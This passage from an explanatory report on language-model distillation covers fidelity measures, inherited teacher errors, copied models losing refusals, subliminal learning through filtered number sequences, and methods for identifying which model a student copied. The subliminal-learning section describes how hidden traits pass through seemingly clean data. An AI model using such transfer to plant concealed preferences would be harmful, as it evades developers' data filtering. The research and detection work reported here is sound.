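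The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's experiment, distillation saved 16,120 chip-hours per student. If training the teacher took 147,000 chip-hours, as R1 did, and the teacher had no other use, a developer would need to distill ten students to save more computing than the teacher used. This estimate is rough, because the chips may not be comparable and the distilled students would also be better than those trained with reinforcement learning. A company usually builds a strong model to sell or use in its own right, and distilling students from it then takes little extra computing.

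This calculation doesn't apply to a copier who uses another company's model, because that company has already paid to train the teacher. The copier pays for the teacher's answers. The sample budget of about $11,000 is less than 4 per cent of what DeepSeek spent on R1's reinforcement learning and related training, a figure that excludes pretraining.

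## How closely the student matches the teacher beyond test scores

A student can score nearly as well as its teacher on tests and still give different answers. Researchers have several ways to measure the difference by comparing the two models' outputs directly.

| Measure | What the researcher calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top-choice agreement | How often both models rank the same token or answer first | How each model spreads the rest of its probability |
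| KL divergence on held-out text | The average gap between their next-token probabilities, on text the student didn't train on | Which differences matter to a user |
| Agreement on errors | Top-choice agreement, counting only the cases the teacher gets wrong | Anything without a right answer |
| Calibration | The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy | Whether the two models make the same mistakes |
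| Similarity as judged by a model | A third model's score for how alike two responses are | Whatever the third model overlooks |

To measure calibration, a researcher groups answers by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

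Measuring KL divergence requires the teacher's probabilities, but someone who has only the teacher's text can still rank two students by comparing their losses on it. Each student's loss is its forward KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which is the same for both. If one student's loss is 0.05 nats per token lower, its forward KL divergence is also 0.05 nats per token lower.

### Small differences add up

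A high rate of agreement per token can be misleading. Suppose that teacher and student always pick their most likely token, and that they agree 99 per cent of the time, independently at each position. The chance that they write the same 500-token response is

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$$

or less than 1 per cent. With 99.9 per cent agreement, the chance is about 61 per cent.

In practice, token disagreements between the student and teacher aren't independent. They tend to cluster where several continuations are about equally good, and after the first disagreement each model continues from its own text. The two responses may still mean the same thing. At ordinary sampling temperatures, the teacher would rarely write the same 500 tokens twice, so a fair comparison also requires measuring how much the teacher's own responses to the same prompt differ.

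KL divergence accumulates in a similar way. For a response of $n$ tokens, it is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the text the teacher might have written up to that point:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\big)\Big]$$

An average gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so a typical response of that length from the teacher would be roughly 150 times less probable under the student than under the teacher. A reader would probably not notice the difference in a single sentence.

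### Accuracy without fidelity

The distinction between fidelity and accuracy comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021). Most of their experiments used image classifiers. They often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that a lack of capacity couldn't explain a poor match.

On handwritten digits, a small network given enough training data agreed with its teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network, ResNet-56, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even with extra synthetic training images. With less training data, this student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher exactly. Adding data made it agree with the teacher more often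 but lowered its accuracy.

When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than a single network, the student's fidelity and accuracy rose together. With a group of five, the highest agreement between student and teacher was 86 per cent. The student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

Some of this agreement would have occurred without copying. If one model answers 75 per cent of questions correctly and another answers 95 per cent correctly, both must be right on at least 70 per cent, so they agree at least that often. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students on a different teacher of the same kind. These controls often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so a figure like "86 per cent agreement" means little without such a control.

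The main problem was optimisation, because the students didn't fully match the teacher even on their training images. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79 per cent agreement on those images after 300 passes through the data and only 83 per cent after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a blend of random weights and the trained teacher's weights. The student settled on a worse solution when the teacher's share of the blend was 25 per cent or less, but reached nearly 100 per cent agreement when it was 37.5 per cent. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training didn't help, giving 77.1 per cent agreement on test images against 77.2 per cent from random weights.

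This may matter for language models, since their students usually start from a pretrained model. A student that shares the teacher's pretrained weights could start close enough to the teacher to copy it well, unlike a student from another model family. This is an extrapolation from a small image network.

### When matching the teacher helps

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied how much data the student had compared with the teacher, using image classifiers and small GPT-style models trained on books. With 10 per cent of CIFAR-100, a student trained on the labels was 35.4 per cent accurate, and the teacher's soft targets added 25.5 percentage points. With the whole dataset, they added only 2.1.

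The students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in agreement with the teacher, though none reached 100 per cent agreement. This narrows the 2021 conclusion without overturning it. Matching the teacher helps a student with little data a lot, because it has few other ways to learn what the teacher knows, but helps much less when the student has seen all the teacher's data. Someone copying a model nearly always has far less data than the teacher's developer did, so the results for students with little data are probably more relevant to them.

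However, the copier often has no access to soft targets. In the image experiments, replacing them with the teacher's top answer consistently reduced the gain. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that distillation made image classifiers' internal features more like the teacher's than training on labels did, but often made language models' features less like the teacher's. Explanations of distillation that work for image classifiers may therefore fail for language models.

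### Inheriting the teacher's mistakes

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text to find out whether a student copies its teacher's right answers or its wrong ones. They compared each distilled student with two kinds of control, one trained on the ordinary labels alone and the other trained on the labels and a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the student resembled the real teacher more than both controls did.

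In some image experiments, almost nothing transferred. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 categories, distilled students disagreed with their teacher on 15.1 per cent of test images, and students trained on labels disagreed on 15.3 per cent. The fake teacher often produced the most accurate students, which suggests that part of the benefit of distillation comes simply from softening the labels. (Lanzillotta and colleagues tested softened labels too, and found that they couldn't explain the large gains with scarce data.)

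Distillation transferred much more of the teacher's behaviour when the researchers trained the teacher on distorted images, which kept it from fitting its training labels almost perfectly. The distilled students disagreed with this teacher 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for students trained on labels. Agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 12 points, far more than agreement on its correct answers.

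The strongest transfer was in language, but the models were tiny. Nano-GPT predicts Shakespeare one character at a time, from a set of 65. Compared with the best control, a distilled copy agreed with its teacher just over 2 percentage points more often when the teacher was right, and up to 10 points more often when the teacher was wrong. With a student half as wide, the largest increases were about 1.9 points when the teacher was right and 6.3 points when the teacher was wrong.

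In another test, the researchers replaced "the" with "tha" throughout the teacher's training text. They then counted how often each model completed "th" with "a" or "e". The percentages in the table are the weight that training gave to the teacher rather than the correct text.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control, no teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Student, 10% teacher | 106 | 676 |
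| Student, 50% teacher | 199 | 583 |
| Student, 90% teacher | 436 | 344 |

The control also sometimes wrote "tha", presumably as the start of words such as "that". A student that relied mostly on the teacher copied the error almost completely, while one that relied mostly on the correct text didn't copy it at all.

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the pattern through the training gradient. If training gives the teacher a weight of $\alpha$, then for a wrong answer $k$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit is

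$$q_k-\alpha p_k$$

where $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Training lowers the logit when this is positive and raises it when it is negative. The more probability the teacher gives to a wrong answer, the less training discourages the student from giving it too. When the teacher is right and confident, its probabilities are nearly the same as the label, so they teach the student little that is new.

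Distillation can raise agreement more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones even if the student has no bias towards mistakes. Models trained separately already tend to agree on the questions the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise. Suppose a control agrees with the teacher on 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If distillation closes a tenth of the gap to full agreement in each case, agreement rises by 1 point on the right answers and 6 points on the wrong ones.

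Errors copied from the teacher are still a practical problem, because a student trained only on the teacher's text has no correct labels to counteract them. Filtering removes wrong answers that a checker can recognise, but many errors, such as a false claim in a long essay, are hard to check automatically. Shared errors are also more useful than shared correct answers for identifying which teacher a student learned from.

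### Agreement in larger language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied more realistic models, though still small by current standards. Their students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their largest teacher had 14 billion. They measured how often the student's final answer matched the teacher's, and compared the reasoning of the two using BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words.

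Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's average score on mathematics by 10.4 per cent and the 7-billion-parameter student's by only 0.2 per cent. But students that performed better didn't generally agree more with their teachers. Across six sets of arithmetic and algebra problems, the rank correlation between performance and agreement ranged from −0.09 to −0.63 and was statistically significant on only two sets. The correlation between performance and similarity to the teacher's reasoning was close to zero on most sets and significant on none.

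"Performance" here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, because the paper also reports that it falls sharply as students get larger. A student that already agreed with its teacher on an easy test had little room to improve, which would produce a negative correlation even if copying the teacher did no harm.

A student can reason differently from its teacher and still depend on accurate information from it. When Ramesh and colleagues added a little random noise to the teacher's logits, the students' scores dropped slightly. With heavy noise, one half-billion-parameter student's mathematics score fell from 55.9 per cent to 5.9 per cent.

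BLEU may exaggerate that difference, because two solutions can use the same method in different words. The researchers therefore also measured similarity of meaning, using a model that represents each response as a list of numbers. The two measures ranked the students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. But two solutions that differ only in one crucial step might still score high on a general measure of meaning.

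### Uncertainty and variety

A student can also match the teacher's average answer without matching how much the teacher's answers vary. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* distinguishes variation among one student's answers to the same prompt from variation among students trained in the same way. Ideally, the first would match the teacher's variation and the second would be close to zero.

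The language experiments used GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student, with biomedical questions. Students that trained on one sampled answer per question gave noticeably less varied answers than the teacher. The paper attributes this to seeing only one draw from a wide distribution. But in a later experiment, students that all trained on the same teacher answers gave answers about as varied as the teacher's, or very slightly more so.

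Training on one answer per question needn't make a student less varied. If the answers are sampled fairly and the student learns general patterns across many similar questions, the training loss still pushes it towards the teacher's whole distribution. A student that memorises the single answer to each question will lose variety. More answers per question should then help, and they did, modestly. With three answers each, the students' similarity to reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.346, and to 0.353 when training also accounted for how variable each model was. The same method raised a measure of how well the student's variation tracked the teacher's from 0.07 to 0.13, which is still very low. Using three answers also requires about three times as much teacher text.

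The second kind of variation came from small random changes to DistilGPT2's starting weights. The resulting students differed substantially from each other and matched the teacher less well. Fidelity measured on one student may therefore be a poor guide to the fidelity of another trained with the same method.

### Truthfulness, refusals and other safeguards

A student copied without authorisation might learn the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* addresses a similar concern by trying to improve students after distillation. Its students were GPT-2 models with up to 760 million parameters and Qwen models with up to 1.2 billion.

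The researchers measured the odds that a model gave to a bad answer compared with a good one, such as the claim that fortune cookies come from China compared with the correct answer, San Francisco. They then adjusted each student with a small set of such pairs, while limiting changes to its predictions on other text. Scores for truthfulness and ethics improved by 1.6 to 8.6 per cent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6 per cent.

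This shows that truthfulness can change while perplexity hardly moves, so a developer who checks only perplexity could miss a decline. It doesn't show that distillation caused the original problem, because the results include students' scores before and after the repair but not their teachers' scores. The students might have been just as truthful as their teachers. The tests also compared prepared answers rather than answers the models wrote, and they didn't measure refusals.

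To test the claim about safeguards, a researcher would need refusal rates for three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. Suppose the teacher refuses 95 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. A student whose rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent during distillation has lost safeguards, while one whose rate rises from 5 to 40 per cent has gained some. Both end up refusing much less often than the teacher, so comparing only the teacher with the finished student would miss the difference. The researcher should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

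There are good reasons to expect a student to lose some of the teacher's safety behaviour. Someone who wants to copy mathematics or programming skills doesn't need prompts that make the teacher refuse, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions would discard refusals. Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that the new data doesn't cover, as Thinking Machines Lab found when Qwen3-8B became worse at following instructions. A broad sample of the teacher's conversations would include refusals, though, and a student trained on it could learn to imitate them. Whether a copy is less safe probably depends more on the prompts and the starting model than on distillation itself, but none of these experiments measured that directly.

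### Subliminal learning

A student can pick up some traits from text that doesn't appear to contain them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output with anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it outputs "cat" unusually often.

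The effect depends on teacher and student having the same starting point. Cloud and colleagues didn't observe it when the two came from different base models, and they proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on some piece of text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

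$$d\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}Jd\big)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ \geq\ 0$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves the student closer, whatever the text is about. The calculation holds only if the student and teacher start from the same weights. It also covers only small changes, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that starting from the same weights made no difference to ResNet-20 over hundreds of passes through the data. In the cat experiment, the teacher's behaviour is changed by an instruction rather than by extra training, so the theorem applies only if the instruction acts much like a small change in weights.

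Subliminal learning is mainly a concern for developers who train new models on the output of related ones. Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from that output might not be enough to stop the trait from spreading. Someone copying a closed model usually has to start with a model from a different family, where the effect is much less likely.

Later researchers have disagreed about the mechanism. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggest that some tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trace the effect to the few tokens at which teacher and student would make different predictions, and find that it disappears when they leave those tokens out of training.

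Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on how the student is fine-tuned. LoRA trains low-rank adapters, and the rank sets how many numbers an adapter contains. They used adapters of different ranks to teach Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals.

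| Adapter rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves (%) | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. They also found the effect in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

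The effect also depended on the default instruction at the start of each conversation, which identified the model as Qwen. When the researchers tested the rank-32 student without that instruction, only 12.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves. Most of the effect came from the adapter's changes at the word "Qwen". In one version, where the instruction identified the model as ChatGPT during both training and testing, up to 97.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves.

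Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. This fits the open models they tested, but calling subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA may go too far. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

The student may pick up the teacher's traits through more than one mechanism. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a preference for a particular token passes to the student through the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each token, and that broader behaviour passes through the earlier layers. The experiments used small Pythia and Qwen models. When the training data consisted of number sequences, the last layer accounted for only a small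 part of the effect.

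## Identifying the teacher from the student's outputs

The obvious way to find out which model a student learned from is to ask it. In July 2026, users noticed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes identified itself as Claude. The US government claimed that Moonshot had used distillation, but Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

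### Models that misstate their own name

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study of seven models, reports that K3, when asked ten times on 17 July which model it was, answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. Three days later it answered Kimi every time, probably because its developer, Moonshot, had changed something on its servers. Developers can quickly correct the name a model gives, so a correct name is no evidence that the model wasn't trained on another model's outputs.

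A model calling itself by another model's name isn't strong evidence that it was trained on that model's outputs. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports an August 2026 survey of 190 models, which answered eight short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, five times each. The survey left out services that add hidden instructions, since these can tell the model what to call itself. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. *STEMMA* (2026), which tests whether models keep to one identity under adversarial questioning, also found that models that claimed to be made by another company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

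A model could claim to be ChatGPT because it was distilled from ChatGPT, but ordinary training on web pages could also produce this claim. After ChatGPT's release, many conversations in which an AI assistant says that OpenAI made it appeared on the web. A new model that learns to act as an assistant may complete "I was made by" with "OpenAI" because that name usually comes next. If two companies start from the same open model, or fine-tune on the same public collection of ChatGPT answers, both of their models may also claim to be ChatGPT, even if neither company ever sent OpenAI a prompt.

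Some of the mistakes would be hard to explain by distillation. In the survey, Claude sometimes identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen in Chinese and as DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when the question was in Chinese. The more likely explanation is that Chinese-speaking assistants in the training data are often DeepSeek or Qwen. Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish.

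When a model misidentifies itself, the wrong name is more informative if the model gives it consistently. Several of the Kimi K2 models, when they gave a wrong name, said they were Claude 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers but used more than a dozen different names, which looks more like confusion than copying. Even a consistent wrong name doesn't show whether the developer collected the teacher's answers deliberately or picked them up from public text.

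Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tried to determine whether models that misstate their identity are copying another model or hallucinating. They found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity, then compared the models' outputs using measures such as how often each part of speech appeared. The outputs differed, so they concluded that the models were hallucinating. This reasoning can rule out that a company put its own label on somebody else's model, but not that it distilled one, because a student can write quite differently from its teacher. In the GAD experiments, for example, the best student of GPT-5-Chat wrote answers a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's.

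Deleting the teacher's name from the training data may not stop a student from giving that name as its own. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment with answers from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 1,000 everyday questions. The researchers discarded every example that mentioned a model or a laboratory, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. The students often began to call themselves GPT or Claude. This resembles subliminal learning, but teacher and student came from different families, so a shared starting point can't be the cause. Perhaps the students had already learned from the web what Claude sounds like, so training them to sound like Claude also led them to use its name.

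Even a model that gives its correct name may have little knowledge of itself. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without any default instructions, which model they were. They correctly identified their family but not their size or version. Variengien suspects that a model's picture of itself comes more from text about earlier models than from its own behaviour.

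A wrong name alone proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If 10 out of 100 suspect models have copied Claude, and 80 per cent of the copiers call themselves Claude compared with 20 per cent of the others, then 8 copiers and 18 others use the name. A model that calls itself Claude would therefore have about a 31 per cent chance of being a copy, which is about three times the original 10 per cent but still less than half.

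### Phrases and writing style

Shared phrases have the same weakness. Some models have very regular habits. Rawat and colleagues looked at 200 answers to mathematics questions from each of several models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in all of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. But a suspected student's habits can match those of more than one teacher. The study of K3's identity counted a few verbal habits in replies to questions that encouraged the models to lie.

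| Share of responses (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 |
| The word "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 |
| An em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 |

K3 is much closer to GPT-5.2 than to Claude on the first measure, where Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 is clearest, and its punctuation is also close to GPT-5.2's. The researchers chose these habits by hand and describe the analysis as exploratory. They also told GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, that it was Claude. Its use of "I appreciate" rose from 11 to 61 per cent of responses, although the real Sonnet used the phrase in only 1 per cent. GLM had apparently learned a caricature of Claude, which it could have done without much exposure to Claude's actual output.

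A classifier can use thousands of such habits at once. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They fine-tuned a text-analysis model on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct source 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

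To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the text and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1 |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
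| A translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

Word choice alone was nearly enough to identify the model, but the style survived translation, so it must also involve what a model mentions and how much detail it gives. Sampling temperature mattered much less. A classifier was only 37.9 per cent accurate at telling apart five temperatures of the same Llama model. Related models were also harder to separate, with 59.8 per cent accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5.

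Fine-tuning on a teacher's text passes much of this style to the student. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could tell Llama's and Gemma's own responses apart 96.5 per cent of the time, but the two students' responses only 59.8 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies' responses apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

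Training a classifier on the likely teachers and running it on the suspect's text is a risky way to identify the teacher. In their next experiment, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on all but one of a group of models, then gave each classifier text from the missing model. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. This could mean that Grok learned from ChatGPT, but the classifier had to pick one of the models it was trained on, and ChatGPT may only have been the least different from Grok.

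The result for Microsoft's Phi-4 shows more clearly that a resemblance between two models doesn't establish which one copied the other. The classifier attributed 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4, but the ChatGPT model in the experiment, GPT-4o, came out months before Phi-4. Phi-4's developers trained it largely on synthetic text, so if there was any copying, Phi-4 probably copied GPT-4o. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third.

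### Comparing a suspect with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues' method deals with part of this problem by measuring change. It asks which candidate teacher's text the suspect has come to find more probable since an earlier version, the reference model. Resemblance that was already there before the suspected copying then cancels out. The test has five steps:

1. The tester draws up a list of possible teachers and chooses a reference model, ideally the one that the suspect's developer started from.
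2. Each candidate teacher answers about 200 public questions. These needn't be the questions the suspect trained on.
3. The suspect and the reference model each process every answer, and the tester records the average loss per token.
4. The score for an answer is the reference model's loss minus the suspect's.
5. The tester averages the scores for each candidate and names the one with the highest average.

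If $q$ is the suspect's probability and $r$ is the reference model's, the score for an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{q(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{r(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}$$

Suppose that on teacher A's answers the suspect's loss is 0.60 and the reference model's is 0.90, while on teacher B's answers the losses are 0.40 and 0.45. The suspect assigns higher probability to B's text than to A's, but so does the reference model, presumably because B's writing is more predictable. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the reference model's gives scores of 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so the test identifies A as the teacher.

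The subtraction works because both losses include the teacher's entropy, which drops out and leaves the difference between two forward KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}[s]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the candidate teacher and the divergences are averages per token, so the score estimates how much closer the suspect has moved to that teacher. A tester who looks only at the suspect's loss can easily pick the candidate with the lowest entropy instead of the true teacher.

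Rawat and colleagues first tried the method on students they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned each of four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on roughly 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, using either of two sets of mathematics prompts. This produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. They tested each student on the prompts it had not trained on, with four candidate teachers, and identified the right one for all 19. When they used only the student's loss, without a reference model, they identified the teacher for 2 of the 7 students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and none of the other 12. With the reference model, they also identified the right teacher for all 19 students when the test prompts were about programming.

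The researchers saved copies of one Qwen student during training, and the test identified the right teacher after only 32 examples, for each of the three teachers. The test is therefore sensitive, but a correct match is weak evidence of how much the student copied. Those 32 examples were also the only difference between the student and the reference. A commercial model usually goes through a lot of other training between versions, which could hide such a small signal.

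A more realistic test used seven public models whose makers had openly trained them on DeepSeek-R1's output. Six were DeepSeek's own distilled students, whose exact training prompts were unknown, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, a relative of the s1 model. The ten candidate teachers included several versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The method ranked R1 first for all seven models with both sets of questions.

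### Deciding whether copying occurred

In those experiments, the true teacher was always among the candidates. A real investigator can't assume this, and the method will rank some candidate first even if the suspect model didn't copy any teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence of distillation only if the top candidate's score is far ahead of the second's. It is difficult to choose how large that margin has to be.

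They built 76 test cases by running each of the 19 students with both sets of questions, once with the true teacher on the list and once without. A threshold of 0.067 classified 65 cases correctly, but they had chosen it to fit those same cases. On 28 similar cases from the seven public models, it classified only 15 correctly, about as many as expected by chance.

A fairer check sets the threshold on some cases and tests it on others. The method was right in 63 of 76 cases (83 per cent) when the student model was new but its teacher wasn't, and in 46 (61 per cent) when the teacher was new. Half of the cases were positive, so guessing would have got about 38 right.

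The full detection test is stricter. The margin must exceed the threshold by a statistically significant amount on both sets of questions, and both results must identify the same teacher. The table shows the test's results for each teacher. A false alarm means the test identified another candidate as the teacher after the researchers had removed the true teacher from the list.

| True teacher | Teacher named correctly | Copying detected | False alarms, new student | False alarms, new teacher |
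|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Unlike Llama, the first two teachers write out long reasoning. Llama's students moved towards Llama, but usually by too little to pass a threshold that suited the other two. A threshold low enough for Llama's students produces false alarms for the others. This explanation is tentative because the experiment had only three teachers. A company that suspects someone of copying its model could avoid the problem by training a few students on that model and using them to set the threshold.

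The test detected copying in six of the seven public models and raised no false alarms, using thresholds that the researchers set on the other students of R1. It missed s1.1-32B because the margin was too small with one set of questions. All seven models had the same teacher, so these results don't show how the thresholds would work for a different teacher.

Every student in these experiments had learned from some teacher, so the false alarm rate measures how often the test picks the wrong teacher, but not how often it would flag a developer who had copied nobody.

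### What the reference-based test needs

The test depends heavily on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues ran it on only R1's final answers, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Most of what the students had learned was in the missing reasoning. R1's final answers averaged 284 words on one set of questions, compared with 5,086 words with the reasoning included.

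This is a serious problem for outside investigators, because the companies with the strongest closed models withhold their raw traces. The company that owns the teacher can supply them, but they may not help if the copier never saw them and trained the student only on final answers or summaries. The Llama students come closest to this case. The test identified their teacher every time but rarely produced enough evidence to confirm copying.

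The tester also needs the probability the suspect assigns to each token of text that another model wrote. Anyone can compute this for a suspect with public weights, but most closed services don't provide it. So the test is easy to run on an open student of a closed teacher if the teacher's text is available, but testing a closed student would require its developer's cooperation.

The result also depends on the choice of reference model. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an older instruction-tuned Llama worked as well as the exact starting model. With base models that had not learned to follow instructions as references, the test still identified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a teacher but never identified GPT-OSS-120B. Presumably the score then included the effects of the student's learning to follow instructions, which obscured the teacher's contribution. If the reference had itself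 learned from the teacher, the subtraction would remove part of the evidence.

Rawat and colleagues assume that the student learned from a single teacher, by supervised fine-tuning, in the last stage of its training. They don't know which model the test would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call this a preliminary exploration and say it can't support definite conclusions.

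The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. An earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, came out in November 2024 and is a natural reference for comparison. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, in January 2025. R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. Alibaba may therefore have trained the later version on R1's output, or both companies may have used similar data or methods that weren't on the list of candidates.

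For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the researchers used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model, as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the best reference they had was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored highest. Almost any modern reasoning model would assign such text a higher probability than GPT-2 does, so the ranking may reflect the choice of reference more than the teacher's identity.

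In a second test, the researchers check for a habit of o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. They score each o1 answer twice, once as written and once with those characters replaced by plain codes, and compare the two scores. Four students they had trained on o1's output showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Models they didn't expect to have learned from o1 mostly stayed near zero, although one Gemma 3 model reached 0.037.

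DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.937, more than ten times that of any known student. A gap so much larger than actual distillation produced suggests that something besides distillation contributed. One possible cause is the distant reference model, since R1 could have learned to handle special characters from many sources in the meantime. GPT-OSS-120B also had a large gap, between 0.32 and 0.83 depending on the reference, but OpenAI made both GPT-OSS and o1, so any copying between them would have been within the company.

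These cases show how shared ancestry can lead to a false accusation. Suppose that o1 influenced both R1 and GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS would then have moved towards R1's style without learning anything from R1. The test should favour o1, but OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, so the tester has only a summary to score and o1 comes out too low. R1 publishes its reasoning and takes the top place. A missing or partly hidden ancestor can in this way make a sibling look like a parent. (One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

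### Two other ways to test a suspect

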